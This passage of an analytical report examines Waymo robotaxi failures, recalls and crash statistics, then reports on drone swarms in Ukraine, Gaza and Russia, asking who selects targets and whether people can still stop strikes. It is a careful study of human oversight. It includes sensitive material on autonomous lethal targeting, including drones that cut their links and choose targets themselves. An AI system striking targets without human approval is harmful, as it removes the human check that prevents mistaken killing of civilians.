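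One cause is a failure of perception and the other a failure of decision, and they affect requests for help differently. If a car has not recognised roadworks, nothing triggers a request for help with them. The filing does not mention any car requesting help before it entered the roadworks. Remote assistance protects against uncertainty that the software detects, so it offers little protection when the software makes an error with high confidence.

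Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo during one of the May incidents. He told CBS that there were construction signs and lights, with police in the distance, and that the car sped up. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that he and his fiancée feared for their lives before the car left the freeway. Slade had noticed the hazard, but a robotaxi's design gives passengers no way to steer or brake.

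Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May, the day after the Bay Area incidents. It responded much faster than it had to the school bus problem, probably because a car can usually take ordinary streets instead of a freeway but can't easily avoid schools. The company then recalled 3,871 cars. New software improved their recognition of roadworks and made them slow down when they might be in a work zone. Waymo also gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had already entered a work zone. This change lets people handle more of the contingencies but doesn't make the car request help sooner.

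All the cars had the new software by 29 June. According to Waymo's filing, freeway operations began to resume on 25 June, while *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that freeway rides returned in late July. Both dates can be right if the cars first returned to freeways without passengers.

Even after the fix, three Waymos drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day, another Waymo came up behind a "traffic break" on Interstate 280, in which police cars hold back traffic while workers clear something from the road. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how the car edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitated, until an officer swerved into the gap to block it and the car stayed behind with the other traffic.

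A human driver would have understood the row of patrol cars as an order to stay back, even without a sign or signal. The software apparently treated them as slow traffic that it could pass. The officers dealt with the problem themselves, and the California Highway Patrol said that it had not been in contact with Waymo. Public workers who happened to be there did part of the contingency handling, as firefighters had during the San Francisco blackout.

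California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department's finding that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for earlier ones in May. The order stays in force until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

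In the meantime, Waymo continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. They have the same job that Vasquez had in Tempe, so it matters whether someone else checks that they watch the road.

### The November recalls

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 cars, apparently its whole driverless fleet. For the first recall, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None led to a collision or an injury. Waymo has no software fix yet, so it is keeping the cars off freeways.

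The second recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. The most detailed account, AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, is second-hand. On 8 May 2026, an officer signalled a Waymo to stop at a junction, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

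The car had perceived the officer and made the right decision, but it abandoned that decision once the officer was out of view. A person waiting at the junction would assume the order still applied. Uber's software had a similar weakness in 2018, when it ignored Herzberg's earlier positions each time it changed her category. In both cases the software gave too little weight to what it had detected a few seconds before.

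Waymo finished updating its cars for hand signals on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The traffic break on Interstate 280 happened the same day. Both situations require the car to recognise that the police have replaced the ordinary rules, but a fix for an officer's hand signals may not help with a row of patrol cars. This is a weakness of correcting failures one at a time, since the next situation may look different from those engineers have already taught the software to handle.

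Published accounts of the November incidents and the May collision do not mention any car requesting help from a remote agent beforehand. In Austin, the car did request help but received the wrong answer. A fleet therefore needs both software that detects when it cannot interpret a scene and staff who answer its requests correctly.

### How often the cars crash

Waymo's crash record is better than these cases suggest. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) gives the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers in similar conditions, 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or worse, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

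The figures are Waymo's own, and the result depends on which human drivers it chose for the comparison. But the differences are too large for a moderately unfair comparison to explain. If the true human rate of injury crashes were half of Waymo's estimate, its cars would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

The number of accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 because the company put more cars on the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). But the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per mile was falling.

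Even Waymo's 270 million miles are too few to draw firm conclusions about deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so average human driving over that distance would lead to about three. A fleet no safer than average would drive that far without a death about one time in 20 by chance. The record also provides little evidence about freeways, since Waymo only began offering passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025.

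Koopman also objects that most of those miles were driven with older software. The school bus fault appeared with a single release in August 2025, after the fleet had driven safely for many millions of miles. A good record is still some evidence that the next version will be safe, because most of the design carries over, but it cannot rule out a new fault in situations the cars rarely encounter.

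A crash rate also leaves out most of the failures described here. The car in Austin, the cars that entered closed freeway lanes in 2026 and the one on Interstate 280 hit nobody, so a count of injury crashes would not include them. The rate doesn't show who prevented other crashes either, because it combines the effects of the software, the remote staff, the choice of roads and the alertness of other drivers.

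Investigators have the opposite problem because they start from failures, so they do not see the occasions when an agent answered correctly or a car drove round a closed lane successfully. Waymo's 11 closed-lane incidents last autumn would mean a failure rate of about 1 in 9 if its cars had met 100 closures, and about 1 in 9,000 if they had met 100,000. Similarly, if the agent in Michigan answered one in 50 questions about school buses wrongly, the work would need to be divided differently, but if it answered one in a million wrongly, adding a second agent to check its answers might be enough. Waymo holds the records needed to work out both rates, and regulators could require it to publish them.

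## Reports of drone swarms in combat

There appears to be no public investigation of a drone swarm in combat to compare with those of the self-driving car crashes. Most of what outsiders know comes from a few soldiers, the companies that sell the software, and officials of countries at war.

### Three drones and a trench

The best-known report is The Wall Street Journal's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* (2025). It describes three Ukrainian drones that flew to a Russian position at night and decided among themselves when to strike. They used software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company founded in 2023. The Journal's main sources were a senior Ukrainian officer and Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer's chief executive.

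The officer described a common mission, according to the extract on Slashdot. An operator gives the drones a zone to search and orders them to engage when they spot an enemy position. One drone scouts and maps a route for two others, which carry small bombs. Those two then decide which will drop its bombs and when. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) summarises the same report and adds that the scout identifies the target.

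According to this account, a person chose the area and ordered the attack before the target had been found. The scout drone then found the target, and the bomber drones decided among themselves when and in what order to strike, which is the kind of problem that auction and consensus methods can solve.

The officer's unit had used the software more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, and he said that other units had flown up to eight. Kupriienko said that the company had tested it with 25. The officer's figure for his own unit is the most reliable, since he had first-hand knowledge and was not selling anything. The report also mentions that the drones initially overloaded their network by sending one another too much information. The company is unlikely to have invented this fault, which makes the rest of the report a little more believable.

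According to *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026), Kupriienko said that one swarm can include up to 690 drones. An earlier edition of the same newsletter (Kryzhanivska, 2025) gives 690 as the limit on simultaneous connections to the system. The number therefore seems to describe capacity, and there is no report of anyone flying a swarm of that size.

### Nine people reduced to three

The software reportedly cuts the crew for such a mission from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and an operator. None of the published accounts lists the nine original jobs. The simplest explanation is that three drones would otherwise need three crews, each with its own planner, navigator and pilot. This is a guess, but SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* does report that each drone would need its own pilot without the software.

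If the guess is right, the two pilots missing from the crew used to fly their drones and watch the ground through the cameras. Software now flies the drones, and the scout does most of the watching. Crews also had to agree on who would attack first and what to do if a battery ran low, and the drones now decide both. Some of the work has moved to Swarmer's engineers, who have to anticipate lost links, navigation errors and faulty payloads before launch.

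Fewer people also means fewer chances to catch a mistake. Hutchins's sailors caught one another's errors because their jobs overlapped. If three crews are watching the same trench, one may notice that the soldiers in it are trying to surrender. A single operator supervising the whole group of drones has nobody to point this out.

The reduction from nine to three does not count much of the physical work. Kupriienko told Euromaidan Press (*Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn*) that each drone still needs a team to carry, prepare and check it, and that this is what limits how many drones one person can use. An operator could potentially control 20 or more, but in practice operators controlled fewer.

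He also said that someone just out of school can learn the system in half an hour, while an experienced pilot takes a few hours because pilots keep asking "what if?" He called those the most valuable questions. Bainbridge's argument suggests that half an hour of training may be enough for an ordinary mission, but that a beginner who has never flown a drone by hand knows less than an experienced pilot about what can go wrong.

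People now do part of the perceiving before launch. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, argue that people must check intelligence about a target before they commit drones to it, because there may be little chance to correct errors once communications fail. (Alex Fink runs Swarmer's American side.) A pilot who arrived over a supposed command post and found a farmhouse could turn away. If nobody is watching when the drones arrive, the analyst who checked the location may have been the last person able to prevent a mistaken attack.

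### How much swarming there has been

In Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming*, Swarmer's Kupriienko claimed more than 70,000 operations. Euromaidan Press gave the company's own total as over 82,000 in October 2025, and Swarmer's share prospectus of March 2026 reported more than 100,000 missions since April 2024 (Swarmer, 2026). Yet RUSI judged in July 2026 that swarms had not been used "on any meaningful scale" on Ukraine's battlefields.

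Even 100,000 missions is a small share of the drone missions flown in this war. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a single branch of its military, flew 710,564 missions between September and November 2026, or about 237,000 a month, according to UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026). Swarmer averaged about 4,300 a month over the 23 months before its prospectus, less than 2% of the branch's monthly rate. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and drone use has been growing.

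Swarmer's definition of a mission is also unclear. Reaching 70,000 missions would take 700 units that had each used the software a hundred times, as the officer's has. Other units may use it much more than his does, but the total could also include missions in which the software guided a single drone. Fink and Westlake write only that it has "supported" the missions. A useful count would show how many drones flew on each mission and whether they divided any work among themselves.

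RUSI and Swarmer define a swarm similarly. RUSI defines it as a group of collectively intelligent drones that react to new situations autonomously, which excludes "single operator, multi-platform" operation. Kupriienko's definition is, if anything, stricter. Every drone must know everything about all the others and be able to decide independently, with no leader and no single point of failure. The trench mission might not qualify, since the two bombers follow a route from one scout. Kupriienko acknowledged in spring 2026 that cooperative autonomy was not yet widespread.

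By Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's looser definition, the three drones count as a small swarm, so the officer's account and RUSI's judgement can both be correct. Small groups of drones have very probably coordinated their attacks in Ukraine since 2024 or 2025, but there is no good evidence that large groups have.

Ukrainian officials mostly support this reading. In The Standard's May 2026 report, *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*, the head of the defence ministry's AI centre says swarms are being tested, and the deputy commander-in-chief calls the projects growing but "not large-scale". In July, Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, Ukraine's chief of electronic and cyber warfare, told Rozouvan (*Still significant limits on UAV swarms*, 2026) that swarming software exists but is "not combat proven yet". His definition requires drones to strike without an operator's involvement, so a mission in which a person approves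 the target would not count, however well the drones cooperated.

These officials play swarms down even though they could gain from making their forces look advanced, which gives their accounts some weight. But they may be hiding something, and the head of the AI centre said there was much he could not discuss. Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law, a rival developer, calls swarms "totally overhyped", but his company promotes a broader kind of autonomy.

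The number of drones in an attack is weak evidence that they formed a swarm. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) says people routinely mislabel Russia's mass attacks with Shahed drones as swarms. Pavlenko points out that Russia launches hundreds at once but they do not arrive together. In March 2026, Russian commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an article from The Economist, suggests that swarms may have played a role in these strikes. But hundreds of pilots following a well-planned schedule could produce much the same effect.

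### Drones that wait for an order

Sine Engineering, another Ukrainian company, makes a system called Pasika ("apiary") that leaves more of the work to the operator. The operator assigns areas on a map, and the drones fly there by themselves, avoid one another and circle. They attack only after the operator has identified a target and ordered a strike.

The founders insist Pasika is not an autonomous swarm, according to BitcoinEthereumNews' *New Setup Turns Ukrainian Drone Operators Into Squadron Commanders*, a copy of a Forbes article. The drones fly themselves to the area, and the operator switches between their cameras, looks for and recognises targets, and chooses which to attack. Some drones also carry another company's guidance software, which steers them to a target after the operator has selected it.

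Circling gives each drone a long "neglect time", Olsen and Goodrich's term for how long a robot can be left unattended, so the operator can deal with one drone while the others wait. A circling drone is similar to a driverless car that stops and signals for help, but it can wait only as long as its battery lasts.

A soldier with the call sign Samosud told The Economist that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast to stop with individual drones. This is first-hand evidence that soldiers use Pasika, but only one soldier's opinion of how well it works. Sine claims that Pasika makes operations three to five times as efficient but does not explain how it measured efficiency.

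Pasika can also send drones to bomb buildings and firing positions that somebody located earlier. A person still chose the target in these cases, but may not have looked at it again before the attack.

The firmest official confirmation of group control concerns cargo delivery. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and software plans routes for the whole group. The operator can switch between drones with one click and takes manual control only in the last minutes. The ministry credits the system with helping one battalion double its deliveries within a month, but it does not give the starting number. The operator therefore handles the final stage, which Pasika's add-on guidance leaves to software after a person has chosen the target.

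### Gaza in 2021

Israel may have used a drone swarm in combat several years before Ukraine did. In May 2021, a company of paratroopers sent small groups of drones over Gaza to look for rocket launch sites. An Israeli officer identified only as "M." counted more than 30 sorties, according to TurDef's *Israel Uses AI-Controlled Drone Swarms in Combat*. He said the swarms collected intelligence and helped other drones to attack.

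According to M. and UAS Vision, each drone watched its own patch of ground, and when one detected a launch, other armed aircraft or ground units attacked the source. Fox News, citing New Scientist, instead describes a swarm that both located and attacked targets. M.'s account is better evidence because he was describing his own side's operations, although the Israeli military has an interest in presenting those operations favorably.

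Defense Update gives the fullest account of who made the decisions. The drones found and designated possible targets, soldiers at the company's command post assessed them, and the unit struck the ones selected. This took minutes. Previously, requests to fire passed up through several levels of command, which could take hours, but company commanders could now approve attacks themselves.

Target approval in Gaza therefore moved from one person to another who was closer to the fighting. The company commander may have known the local situation better than staff at a distant headquarters. But fewer people could question a doubtful target, and they had less time to do so.

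It is uncertain whether the drones formed a swarm. M. said they could communicate with one another, but The Economist says it is unclear how they did so. A person could have assigned every patch before launch, which would have left the drones little to coordinate.

### Russian, Chinese and American systems

In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described the V2U, a Russian attack drone. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), its first known use in combat was in February 2025, and it may be able to operate in a swarm. Bondar (2026) judges in the CSIS report *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that the V2U is likely a fully autonomous weapon. Russia has continued to use it despite civilian casualties.

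Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them. Wreckage is stronger evidence than marketing material, even when it is the enemy who examines it. If there is no link, nobody can approve the target after launch or call the drone back. The missing parts do not prove that the drone chooses its own targets, because it could fly to a programmed position. Bondar bases the claim that it does choose them on how the drones behaved in battle, which is harder for outsiders to check.

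The V2Us reportedly coordinate by recognising one another's markings. The Economist describes them attacking targets in order of priority, with a later drone attacking if an earlier one misses. But Pavlenko told Janes in July 2026 that Russia had not yet achieved swarming. He may have been using his stricter definition or doubting that the V2Us coordinate, and in either case the V2U is better evidence of autonomy than of swarming.

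Another Russian company, Kronshtadt, has promoted swarms since 2021. In its concept, an operator plans the mission and designates the targets, and software assigns tasks to the aircraft. Bondar found no public evidence that anyone had fielded the system, and Ukrainian soldiers she interviewed had not seen it. Since Russia readily tests unfinished weapons in combat, she takes this as a sign that the system does not yet work.

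Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance. She adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. These claims do not establish that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets or worked as a group.

China is developing swarms, according to SAN, but there appear to be no public reports of it using one in combat.

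American evidence comes from tests. According to Army Recognition's *Auterion conducts first U.S. kinetic drone swarm strike controlled by single operator* (2026), Auterion called its three-drone trial at Camp Blanding in January 2026 a "combat drone swarm strike", but it took place on a firing range. If one drone is lost, another can take over its target, according to iHLS. The Economist writes that this capability may already be in use in Ukraine, but does not name a unit or mission. The Pentagon is also working with Swarmer and the American company Powerus to develop swarms, according to an automatically generated summary in OECD's *Pentagon Partners with Ukrainian Firm for AI-Driven Drone Swarm Technology* (2026).

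### "A human makes the final decision"

Swarmer, like many armed forces, says that a person makes the final decision to strike. How much control that person has depends on whether they see the individual target, how long they have to consider it, and whether they can still stop the attack after approving it.

| System | Who chooses the individual target | Can a person still stop the attack? | Main sources |
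|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer, ordered to search an area | The scout drone, in the officer's account | Unclear | A soldier and the company |
| Swarmer, with a target selected first | Operator | Not reported | The company |
| Pasika | Operator, usually from live video | Yes, until the order to strike; not reported after that | The company and a soldier |
| Israeli drones in Gaza | Soldiers at a command post | Yes, until they order the strike | The military and journalists |
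| Russian V2U | Probably the drone | No, if it has no link | Ukrainian intelligence and CSIS |
| Auterion's test in Florida | Operator, on a screen | Not if the drone loses contact | The company |

Accounts of Swarmer's software differ on whether a person identifies the target before ordering an attack. In the officer's account, the order comes before the scout drone has found anything. The Economist reports that the operator uses the scout to find a target, which the bombers then engage automatically. Fink told AFP that either pilots take manual control once the drones arrive, or operators select the targets and the drones carry out the strikes. He said the technology could not yet be trusted to judge "what's a valid target". The accounts may differ because units use the software differently.

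Kupriienko has described a third arrangement, in which ten drones are ordered to find and strike tanks or jamming equipment somewhere in a marked area. He compares the area to a NATO "kill box". Whoever gives the order is responsible for making sure no civilians are inside. He argues that the drones are not deciding independently, because they follow priorities that people have set. But the software still decides whether a particular shape is a tank. The order closely resembles the one to destroy any tank in a valley, and a weapon carrying out that order would count as autonomous under the Pentagon's directive.

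Kupriienko compares the responsibility to that of soldiers who fire rocket artillery. The comparison is partly fair, since a gunner cannot call back a rocket either. But a rocket lands soon after launch, in a place the gunner chose. The longer drones search an area, the more time civilians have to enter it, and the drones may mistake a tractor for a tank.

Kupriienko told Euromaidan Press that Swarmer's system can also change the target, although he said in the same sentence that the final decision remains with a person. Both claims can be true if the operator must approve the new target as well. Otherwise, the operator decides that there will be a strike but not what it will hit. This is less of a problem when one of Auterion's drones replaces another, because the target is still the one the operator selected.

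None of the accounts from Ukraine states how long an operator has to look at a target. In Gaza the whole sequence took minutes, and the assessment was only part of it. An officer who orders drones to search an area can think for an hour before launch, but has no time to think once the drones find something.

Kryzhanivska summarises Kupriienko as saying that an operator can step in when a single drone goes wrong but that with a swarm this "becomes impossible". He may only have meant that nobody can correct dozens of drones one by one. Ordering them all to return would be much easier, as long as the link still works, but the published accounts do not mention whether Swarmer's software has such a command. Without one, the supervisor could do little more than watch, and the attack would be a removed task once it had begun.

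Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that ten drones near Chasiv Yar cut their communications in about mid-2024, searched for targets by themselves and killed Russian soldiers. If this is true, no human made the attack decisions. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the claim to him alone, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. The Decoder cites a CSIS report as finding that people still make all the attack decisions, presumably in Ukraine's forces, given what CSIS concluded about the V2U.

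One developer's account is not enough to establish that the attack happened. If it did, people chose the place and switched on the autonomous mode, and the drones did everything else. Such an attack would be very hard to investigate, because drones that have cut their communication link may leave no video or operator's log.
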